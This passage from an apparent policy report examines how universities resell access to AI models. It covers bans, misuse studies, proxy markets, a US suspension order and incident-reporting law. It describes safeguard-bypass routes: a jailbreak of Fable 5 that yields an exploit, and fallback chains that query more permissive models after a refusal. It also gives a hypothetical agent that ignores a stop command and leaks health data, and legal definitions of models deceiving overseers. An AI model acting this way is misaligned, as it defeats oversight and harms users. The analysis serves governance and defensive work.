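These figures don't give an error rate. The 42,000 reversals come to less than 0.4 per cent of all bans, but many people who lose an account wrongly may never appeal. Many of the other banned accounts may be throwaways whose owners open new ones, in which case bans on established customers would be wrong more often than the average suggests. The share of successful appeals could have tripled because Anthropic made more mistakes or because it reviewed appeals more carefully. The totals also don't separate organisations from individuals. A reseller can conclude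 only that wrongful bans happen often enough to plan for.

### What 832 banned accounts reveal

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Most of them (560) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move between computers inside a network they had already broken into, but these accounts had the highest average risk scores.

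The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic also designed the score.

In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the riskiest users stood out by what they asked Claude to do inside a live network and by how far they had automated the attack. A reseller that sees only spending and login times would notice neither. Four fifths of the accounts had used Claude Code, but people who used only the chat website or the API had similar risk scores, so a university has little reason to assume that its chat service is safer than its programmers' API keys. The number of methods was also a poor guide to risk, since the least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled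 about 20.

Guru and colleagues studied only accounts that Anthropic had already judged malicious and that had enough detail to classify. They didn't compare them with security researchers, who also write malware and test ways to avoid detection, so the study can't show universities how often the same requests come from a classroom. Anthropic directs some security work of this kind to its verification programme for defenders, and a lecturer who plans a course on malware should apply well before the first class.

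### Five research projects that Anthropic could not judge

Intentions are even harder to judge in biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could help develop either treatments or biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not allege that the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

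| Research | How the scientist got access | What Anthropic's filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more transmissible | A covert platform for dozens of life scientists, whose developers also used unauthorised resellers | Blocked the requests that led to the investigation |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | The scientist's own account, with a disguised location | Confined the work to weaker models |
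| How relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | An unauthorised reseller with more than a dozen customers | Let Claude draft a whole grant application |
| A collection of venom toxins | An account used from an unsupported region | Allowed most of the work |
| Redesigned toxins for a national programme | Accounts used from an unsupported region | Allowed most of the work |

Two of the five cases therefore involved resellers, both unauthorised. Anthropic describes no case in which a university's service supplied the access.

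In the last two cases, the stated reason for the bans was location. Anthropic does not offer Claude in those countries, so it could close the accounts without deciding whether the toxin research was legitimate. It could not use location as a reason to ban a scientist in Göttingen or Oslo, so it would have to judge the research or ask someone who could.

A university that employed these scientists could have told Anthropic who was paying for the work, whether a biosafety committee had approved it and whether the laboratory was equipped for it. Anthropic had to infer this from the text. It became more suspicious of the chikungunya project because the application suggested civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute. A research office could have explained that arrangement or confirmed that something was wrong.

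But a university's approval is useful only if the university is trustworthy and well informed. Four of the five projects had links to a state, and an institution involved in a secret weapons programme would presumably vouch for its own staff. A university may also know less about its researchers' work than it thinks. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, in which most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. In the fifth case, the scientist told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports, so the people who read those reports may have known less about the project than Anthropic did.

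An institution's knowledge of its researchers is most useful when the developer already has reason to trust the institution. If Claude refused to help a virologist at a Max Planck institute, GWDG could ask the institute's biosafety officer to confirm that the work was approved. GWDG could then send Anthropic the approval number and a contact, but none of the research. This would work better than a general rule against certain institutions. When Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

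Anthropic similarly argues that filters alone can't separate good from harmful uses of such research, and that safe access requires information about accounts and institutions, some data retention, and special programmes for trusted users. The bans achieved little in the chikungunya case. The platform's operator was back within days and later used more permissive models for prompts that Claude would refuse.

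### The trade in unauthorised access

Anthropic's September investigation also found a large market in unauthorised access to Claude. The sellers, often called proxy services, open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. They then sell access to people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Some also save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI companies as training data.

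Buyers can't always tell which model they are using. Anthropic says that over ten days, Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through more than 5,000 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. One of them, an engineer, revealed working passwords from several major Chinese companies. NTNU avoids this risk because it runs Moonshot's model on its own computers. A university that bought the hosted service, directly or through an aggregator, could have sent its users' text to a company not named in its contract.

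The largest operation Anthropic measured involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, which it attributes to Alibaba. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group. These figures come from Anthropic's own investigation of its competitors, and outsiders can't easily check how it linked the accounts to them, so any single total is less well supported than the existence of such a market.

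Criminals can also use stolen keys to pass as legitimate customers. Hackers whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks, breaking into a French retail chain and probing another company's systems. The requests would have appeared to come from the key's rightful owner. If someone stole a key from one of GWDG's customers, the supplier would question GWDG, and the researcher who owned the key might be the first suspect.

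A public reseller's traffic can look like an illicit reseller's, because many unrelated people send requests through a single account, on every subject and at all hours. Anthropic looks for irregular activity and technical signs of proxy services, then tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them. If it sees signs of unauthorised resale, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that don't. A gateway that grew from one faculty to 40 colleges without telling its supplier could easily trigger such a check.

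A reseller can reduce that risk with little effort. It should keep its written permission to resell at hand, tell the supplier which institutions it serves, and send requests from fixed network addresses. It also needs a named employee who can complete an identity check for the organisation. Otherwise, a request to verify "the user" may go to a shared mailbox that no one is responsible for.

### How a US order removed two models in June 2026

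Sometimes a customer loses access to a model even though nobody on its account has done anything wrong. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called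 it the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its other models remained available.

The government feared that people could get around the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that conversations with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the order. Amazon also sells Claude through its cloud service, Bedrock, so its own safety research contributed to its customers losing a model.

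Anthropic called the problem narrow and thought the order was disproportionate. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit in its tests.

The government had some reason to worry, because only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general use. A weakness in those safeguards could therefore matter more than the first example suggested. But that example did not show that anyone had reached the more dangerous abilities. If Anthropic's tests were right, people could still get the same help from several other models after Fable 5 was removed.

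On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user.

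*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Anthropic gave no date for AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, and promised only to restore access as quickly as possible. Buying through a cloud host had not protected customers from the order, and it left them less certain when the model would return.

### What resellers lost and how they could adapt

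The suspension also affected services that had built Fable 5 into their own products. At GitLab, a platform for software developers, people who chose the model in a chat tool got only errors until GitLab removed it from the menu. They then had to pick another model by hand, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026). Vercel, an aggregator, told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when the model would return. A university that bought from Vercel would have had no more information to give its own users.

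Universities may not know everywhere they use a particular model, because some uses are built into other companies' software. A reseller should look for these indirect uses before a model becomes unavailable. It should also record when it suspended the model and what replaced it, since a customer may later ask which model produced a particular answer.

On 25 June, Stanford University enabled Claude Opus 4.8 and two smaller Claude models for all users of its AI service. This may have been unrelated to the order, but it gave people at Stanford three models that the order did not affect.

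#### Checking who may use a model

US universities already have experience with controls based on nationality. Under US rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the country can count as an export, even if nothing crosses a border. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* explains when such access may need an additional review, which the university's research security office helps with. That kind of review suits a laboratory with a few visiting researchers, but a gateway has to make decisions for thousands of people, each in a fraction of a second.

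It could do so if the login system supplied verified attributes, meaning facts about a user that their institution has checked. These could be yes-or-no answers to whether the person may use an export-controlled model, is an adult, or belongs to an approved biology project. The college would keep the passport or the committee's decision, and the reseller would receive only the answer. Feide already does something similar when it tells GPT UiO which institution a user belongs to.

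Such a system would probably not have kept Fable 5 available in June. Anthropic had no time to arrange to rely on other organisations' checks, and most users in Norway or Germany would have failed the nationality test anyway. The system could have helped an American university if the order had lasted for months. Collecting everyone's nationality just in case would be excessive, and dividing a research group by nationality would be unpleasant even if the law required it. Resellers should instead find out which office at each customer could confirm users' nationality if needed.

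Resellers can already use other attributes to decide who gets access. Before customers can use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI makes them set up a project and list the network addresses that may send requests. A reseller could limit such a model to security researchers whose institutions have approved their work, and keep everyone else on the ordinary models.

#### Choosing a fallback model

A fallback model takes over when the usual one is unavailable. Another Claude model would have been enough in June, but not at Duke University on the afternoon of 5 September, when Anthropic's Sonnet, Opus and Fable models were unavailable through the university's gateway. Users who needed an answer in the meantime had to turn to another developer's model. The university reported signs of recovery about an hour after announcing the problem. Duke OIT's *AI Gateway* (2026) gives no cause, so nothing suggests a ban.

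A second cloud host can keep models available if the first suspends an institution's account. In July the University of Minnesota added OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock to a gateway that already reached them through Microsoft. If Microsoft suspended the university's account, the university could still use the same models through Amazon, but it would lose access through both hosts to any model OpenAI withdrew.

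Duke OIT makes such changes easier by letting programmers request "duke-current" instead of a specific model. OIT decides which model that name refers to, so nobody has to rewrite these programs when it replaces an old model. The university designed this for planned retirements, but it would work in an emergency too. The replacement may behave differently, so a college that has tested its student advice chatbot on Claude should also test it on the fallback. Users should be able to see which model answered.

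The reseller must also check the contracts before an emergency, because switching from Claude to GPT sends the text to another company, perhaps in another country. Oslo's customers would have to consent if personal data left the European Economic Area.

Resellers need to be more careful with fallbacks that start when a model refuses a request. After Fable 5 returned, Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* recommended them because the new filter sometimes blocked routine coding. Vercel's gateway can try a list of other models in turn until one accepts. This is convenient for a student with a harmless bug, but the covert platform in the chikungunya case used the same method to get answers that Claude would have refused. The University of Minnesota had a related reason for adding Bedrock. According to its *Change Log*, Microsoft's mandatory filters can be too restrictive for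 some work.

A reseller should set separate rules for outages and refusals. After an outage, the gateway can switch to another model automatically. After a safety refusal, it should use only a substitute that the developer provides, as Anthropic does with Opus 4.8, and count the refusal in the user's record. If a researcher needs more than that, a person should review the project before the gateway tries a more permissive model.

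## Reporting an incident up and down the chain

A reseller that blocks a user or switches to another model protects only its own customers. Other institutions may be using the same model, and the developer can't correct a fault it hasn't heard about. Reports of a data leak often have to go the other way, from the company that discovers it down to the college whose students it affects. Most of the new laws on AI incidents bind only the developer, so many of these reports depend on contracts between the organizations in the resale chain.

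### Who has to tell whom

The table sorts incidents into five types. The duties in New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027, and the others already apply.

| Incident | Example | Customer institution and reseller | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data breach | A fault shows one student's conversations to another | Reseller tells the customer institution without undue delay; customer institution tells the data protection authority within 72 hours (GDPR) | Tells the party it processes the data for, without undue delay (GDPR) |
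| Security breach without personal data | A stranger uses a programmer's stolen key | Whatever their contracts require | Reports severe incidents in products it makes (Cyber Resilience Act) |
| Harmful output | The model gives a student dangerous advice about a medicine | No duty under the AI laws for an ordinary chat service | Tells the EU's AI Office without undue delay if the harm is serious (AI Act) |
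| Serious misuse | A user writes malware and attacks a hospital | Whatever their contracts require | As for harmful output; also tells US states if the harm is catastrophic (72 hours or 15 days) |
| Model acts outside its instructions | An agent carries on after its user tells it to stop | Whatever their contracts require | As for harmful output; also tells US states if it loses control of the model and someone is hurt (72 hours or 15 days) |

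One event can belong in several rows. If the stranger with the stolen key can also read stored conversations, the programmer's institute has a personal data breach as well.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the clearest rule. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Bad medical advice is not such a breach, even if the question was private. For GPT UiO, Microsoft must tell Oslo about a breach, and Oslo must tell Østfold, which is the controller. Østfold then has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to students is high, Østfold must tell them too.

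The 72 hours begin when the controller becomes aware of the breach. European data protection authorities generally consider a controller aware once its processor has informed it. Oslo and Microsoft must report without undue delay but have no deadline in hours, so a customer institution should write one into its contract.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have also had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. This could apply to developers of coding agents that people install on their computers. GWDG makes no such agents but may still have duties under NIS2, the EU's directive on network security, which requires cloud and data centre providers to give an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours.

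For the last three rows, a European reseller has to rely mainly on its contracts, which may require little reporting. Oslo's agreement requires notice only of anything that could affect performance of the contract. GSA's clause is firmer, giving suppliers to US federal agencies 72 hours to report a material violation.

### What counts as a reportable incident in three US states

California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four events:

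- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

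A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

Few incidents at a university would qualify. If a student used Claude to write phishing emails and stole $2 million, the loss would be far too small. A loss of control qualifies if it injures even one person, but none of the three laws defines "loss of control".

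All three bind the company that trained the model, if training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California gives the developer 15 days after "discovering" the incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours, as Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

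New York also improved the rule on when those 72 hours begin. According to the governor's memo on signing the first version, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), they began when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. A developer could have postponed its deadline by postponing that decision. Under the amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, they also begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois will use only this reasonable-belief test, also with a 72-hour deadline, from 1 January 2027.

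If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations.

These reporting duties do not apply to a university that merely resells the model. A cloud host has no duty to report either, because each law covers only incidents with a developer's own models. Amazon, for example, would not have to report an incident with Claude on Bedrock, even though it trains other models itself. The New York law would also not cover a university that trained a purchased model further on its own texts, unless the university itself used the required computing power.

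Public universities have another reason to think that the laws do not bind them. New York defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another "nongovernmental organization", and so does the engrossed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

Resellers can still report voluntarily, because each state must set up a channel open to the public as well as developers. Authorities must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, so a university cannot be sure that anyone will read its report.

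The laws may also affect resellers indirectly. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the Illinois act will change vendor contracts and companies' incident response plans. However, the 72-hour reporting deadline alone gives a developer little reason to ask its customers for facts sooner, because the 72 hours don't begin until the developer has those facts.

### What the EU requires

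The AI Act sets a lower threshold. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One student's serious self-harm could therefore qualify if a conversation with a chatbot contributed to it. Unlawful discrimination in admissions could also qualify.

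Who has to report an incident depends on the type of system or model. Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days.

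Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promise to send a first report within 2 days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed.

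The scope of Article 55 remains uncertain. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, so it can bind a reseller. If Oslo sold a tool for grading exams, it would have to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone died and 2 days if infrastructure was disrupted. A college using the tool would have to inform Oslo immediately, and then the authority. For uses such as exam grading, these duties start in practice on 2 December 2027.

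Under the July amendments, a provider of a high-risk system that only the AI Office supervises now reports incidents directly to that office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

| Rule | Who must report | What starts the period | Deadline | Does it bind a reseller or platform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days | No |
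| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | Developer determines that an incident occurred, or has reason to believe it | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer | Developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred | 72 hours | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Not specified | Without undue delay | No |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed | Developer learns that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days | No |
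| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider or, where applicable, deployer becomes aware | 2 to 15 days | Yes, if it is the provider |
| GDPR | Controller; processors inform the controller | Controller becomes aware | 72 hours for the controller | Yes, usually as processors |

"No" in the last column means selling or hosting someone else's model creates no duty. A platform that also develops models is responsible for its own.

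### What twenty jurisdictions require

Few other countries fill this gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Australia and the United Kingdom. They were chosen because they have no frontier developer and so have to govern models built elsewhere.

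Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, legal databases and regulators' guidance, using the same search terms throughout. They found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. When a complete search turned up no rule on a topic, they recorded a "confirmed absence", which distinguishes a country without a rule from one that nobody has checked.

Schwab and colleagues found only 27 provisions on incident reporting, many of them non-binding, and recorded 78 cases where a provision was absent. They argue that an enforceable duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Only three provisions had both a deadline and a consequence. Two were EU rules, and the third covers generative AI in Brazil's courts. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own, including Germany, whose duties come from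 EU law.

Schwab and colleagues found only one binding reporting duty in force outside the EU that applies to private organisations. Under rules India adopted in 2026, an online intermediary must report material to the authorities if it involves an offence that another law already makes reportable. An intermediary that fails to act loses its legal protection for what its users post. The rules set no deadline for the report.

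The study excludes the United States and China, so its finding doesn't contradict California's law. It also counts only rules aimed at general-purpose AI, not ordinary data protection law. Under Indian law, an intermediary is an online service that handles other people's material, and a university that resells a model may not be one. But India has shown that a law can put a duty on the party in the middle, while American and European lawmakers have mostly left such duties to contracts.

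Several countries, including Israel and Korea, handle AI incidents through reporting channels they built for other purposes, such as financial supervision. An incident that involves no data leak, service failure or suspicious payment may trigger no duty to report, however serious it is. Universities are particularly exposed because Schwab and colleagues found no education rules that met their threshold for serious incidents. For example, if a model gave a student dangerous medical advice, the incident would fit none of the usual channels.

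They also found no body with the job of combining reports about different models and services. If five colleges each saw one student receive the same dangerous answer, each might dismiss it as a single mistake. A reseller that serves all five could recognise the pattern, but only if the colleges told it about cases no law requires them to report.

### How fifteen days pass before the developer knows

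Suppose a college's engineering lab uses an AI agent to operate a robot arm. On Monday 1 February 2027 the agent ignores a command to stop, and the arm crushes a technician's hand. The agent also posts a file of students' health data on a public website. The college takes five days to tell its reseller, the reseller takes four to tell the cloud host, and the cloud host takes six to tell the developer. Assume the incident counts as loss of control in the US states and as serious harm in the EU.

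| Date | Days since the injury | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 0 | The college discovers the injury and the leak; its 72 hours under the GDPR begin |
| 4 February | 3 | The college's GDPR deadline |
| 6 February | 5 | The college tells the reseller |
| 10 February | 9 | The reseller tells the cloud host |
| 16 February | 15 | The cloud host tells the developer; the periods in California, New York, Illinois and the EU code begin, as does the duty under Article 55 |
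| 19 February | 18 | Deadline in New York and Illinois |
| 3 March | 30 | Deadline in California and under the EU code |

The developer could therefore meet its deadline and still report the injury to California a month after it happened. Even if other labs were running the same agent and the 24-hour rule for imminent danger applied, the developer would have until 17 February to warn an authority. By then, technicians at those labs would have worked beside the agent for 16 days.

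The lab's location in Europe makes no difference, because New York's law applies to models available in the state and does not require the incident to happen there.

The developer might find out sooner on its own. With Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic processes the requests and could notice that the agent kept working after the command to stop, but it still would not know about the technician's hand.

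For a high-risk system after December 2027, delay at the college would leave the reseller less time to report. The 15 days under Article 73 can run from when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so if the reseller is the provider and learns of it on day five, it may have only ten days left. The college would also have broken its own duty to inform the provider immediately.

Delays in passing reports down the chain matter most for data leaks. Suppose the cloud host discovers a leak on 1 February and takes six days to tell the reseller, which takes another four to tell the college. The college learns of it on 11 February and has until 14 February to notify the authority. Students' data could be public for ten days before anyone who knows the students hears about it. The cloud host and the reseller would struggle to argue that they had reported the leak without undue delay.

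The reseller can shorten the upward route without a change in the law. If the college reports within a day, and the reseller tells both the cloud host and the developer a day later, the developer learns of the incident on 3 February. New York's deadline then falls on 6 February, 13 days earlier than in the table.

### The case against more reporting

One objection is that organisations would have to report the same incident several times. The robot arm incident could have to be reported to three US states, the AI Office and a data protection authority, each with its own form. Lawmakers have tried to limit this. The three states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead of their own, though New York would still require a copy. In Europe, the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 explains how the article's duties fit with other EU reporting rules, according to Latham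 & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

Some duplication is worth the effort when no authority combines the reports. A common reference number would let recipients see when reports describe the same event; otherwise they might count the robot arm accident five times.

Privacy is a more serious concern, because students tell chatbots about illness, debt and their families. A reseller that forwarded whole conversations could do more harm than the original incident. But a first report rarely needs to include the conversation. The US states require only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. With a request ID, the supplier can find the exchange in any records it kept, and the college can withhold the student's name.

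Organisations also fear that a report will become evidence against them. According to act legal, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. New York allows a large developer to argue that somebody else caused the harm. India's guidelines go further and propose a national database to which organisations could report without risking a penalty. The database should bring in more reports from honest organisations, but it gives no organisation a reason to report an incident it would rather hide. It suits minor incidents and near misses better than injuries.

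Resellers have a reason to stay silent about misuse, because a university that tells Anthropic a student broke the usage policy gives Anthropic grounds to suspend the account that all the university's customers share. Legal assurances about blame do not remove this risk. The reseller should ask its supplier to agree that a report made promptly and in good faith will not by itself lead to a suspension, as long as the reseller has blocked the user. The supplier has a reason to agree, since it would otherwise know only about the misuse it detects itself.

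Finally, too many trivial reports could hide the serious ones. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses anywhere in their sample, and reporting every odd answer immediately would be excessive. A monthly count by type would be enough to show when an unusual number of colleges had the same problem.

### A one-page reporting procedure

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that each organisation take on the risk tasks for which it has enough information or ability, or much more of either than others in the chain. For incidents, this means the college describes the harm, the reseller identifies the model and its settings, and the developer investigates the model. A reseller can attach the following page to its service agreement. The deadlines in hours are suggestions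 unless the table cites a law.

If anyone is in immediate danger, call the emergency services before following these steps.

| Party | Contact to name in advance | What it does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user | The institution's help desk | Reports what happened and keeps the conversation | At once |
| Customer institution | An incident officer, a deputy and the data protection officer | Tells the reseller; notifies the data protection authority of a personal data breach | 24 hours; 72 hours for the authority (GDPR) |
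| Reseller | A duty officer with a telephone number that works at weekends | Tells the cloud host and developer together; warns other customers at risk | 24 hours; 4 hours if people are in danger |
| Cloud host | The security and abuse contacts in its contract | Sends news of leaks down the chain and of model faults up | 24 hours, if the reseller can negotiate this |
| Developer | The contact route it publishes with each new frontier model | Reports to authorities; tells the reseller what it found | Legal deadlines; a first answer to the reseller within 72 hours |

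The first report should contain:

1. The date, time and time zone of the incident, and when the sender learned of it.
2. The type of incident and a description of two or three sentences.
3. The number of people harmed or still at risk, without their names.
4. The model, the product, the request ID and the user's code.
5. What the sender has already done, and whether the problem continues.
6. Everyone else the sender has told, and a reference number for all parties to use.
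7. A person who can answer questions, with a telephone number.

The reporting party should send the report even if some of these details are missing, and add them later. It should update the other parties every three days until the reseller and the customer institution agree to close the case. Customer institutions should send the reseller their count of near misses once a month, and the reseller should tell all its customer institutions about any pattern it finds.

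## Tracing responsibility after a harmful output or use

Once the parties know that someone was harmed, an investigator has to work out which of them could have prevented it, and the injured person has to decide whom to sue. Both need records from several organisations, some of which delete them within weeks.

### Five questions for an investigator

Suppose a student at a German university takes a prescribed blood thinner. The university buys a chat service from a public computing centre, which built it and sells it under the centre's own name. The student asks the service whether a common painkiller is safe to take with the blood thinner. The reply, generated by a GPT model in Microsoft's cloud, is yes. After a week on both drugs, the student has a stomach bleed and spends ten days in hospital.

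An investigator should ask these questions in order, because each answer narrows the next one:

1. Which model and version wrote the answer? The menu may have said "GPT", but the gateway could have switched to a fallback model that day. Once the investigator knows the exact version, they can ask it the same question 50 times. If it gives the dangerous answer 40 times, other users are probably getting it too. If it does so once, ordinary testing could easily have missed the fault.

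2. What instructions did each party add? OpenAI trained the model, Microsoft runs filters around it, and the computing centre writes hidden instructions that accompany every question. The university may have added its own. An instruction to keep answers short, which somebody wrote to save money, could have removed a warning about bleeding. The investigator can test this by removing one layer at a time.

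3. What did the user ask? The investigator needs the whole conversation. If the student never mentioned the blood thinner, the model may have given a reasonable answer to a different question.

4. Who relied on the answer? Here it was the student. If a nurse at the student health service had pasted the question in and passed on the reply, a trained person would have had the chance to catch the mistake.

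5. Who could have prevented the harm? This depends on what each party knew as well as what it could do. The computing centre could have blocked questions about drug combinations, but it had little reason to do so unless someone had told it about bad answers.

| Question | Who has the evidence | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The computing centre and Microsoft | The gateway records only "GPT", or Microsoft retires the version |
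| Added instructions | Each party, for its own part | Somebody edits the instructions without keeping the old text |
| The conversation | The student, and the centre if it stores chats | The student deletes it; Microsoft deletes any copy within 30 days |
| Who relied on it | The student and anyone who passed the answer on | People forget, or disagree about what they said |
| Who could have prevented it | All four organisations, in test results and earlier complaints | Nobody discloses them without a court order |

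### Why few published incidents prove little

Public incident databases are poorly suited to finding earlier cases that involve resale. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used 9,001 AI incidents from three such databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, to study whether companies had warned investors about the risks behind them. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports with the US securities regulator both before and after the event.

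Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, read the records and identified who held each position in the supply chain. A human coder checked a sample of 100 incidents. The codebook uses the AI Act's definitions of provider and deployer. It adds a third position, the upstream provider, the party that supplied the component that failed or through which the harm occurred.

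For each position, the coder recorded whether the sources named the party, described it without a name ("a US regional bank") or left it unknown. For the upstream provider, the coder had to decide which component had failed before deciding who had supplied it. This order stops a coder from blaming OpenAI just because a headline mentions ChatGPT.

Allmendinger and colleagues do not publish how often they could identify each position. The nearest figure is for deliberate misuse, where the sources named no provider or deployer in 1,706 of 3,828 incidents (45 per cent). It was apparently harder to establish who had used a system than who had made it, since the two models agreed less on deployers than on providers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers and 0.86 to 0.92 for providers.

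Allmendinger and colleagues added only 53 incidents when they also counted upstream providers. Their sample includes only companies that file with the US regulator, so the small increase doesn't mean that upstream faults are rare. OpenAI does not file, yet it is linked to more incidents than any company that does, except Google's parent, Alphabet.

In one incident in the study, a graduate student asked Google's Gemini for homework help and got a message telling them to die. The coders recorded no deployer because the student was using the chatbot privately. Applied to the injured student's case, the same reasoning would oddly omit the university and record the computing centre as the provider and OpenAI as the upstream provider. The codebook would also assign no role to a reseller that only issues keys, as GWDG does for Microsoft Foundry.

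The databases also depend on press coverage, which favours large companies in English-speaking countries. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. A mistake by GPT UiO at a Norwegian college would enter a database only if a journalist heard of it, and the article might mention only ChatGPT. Finding no published incidents in resold services would therefore be weak evidence that the services are safe.

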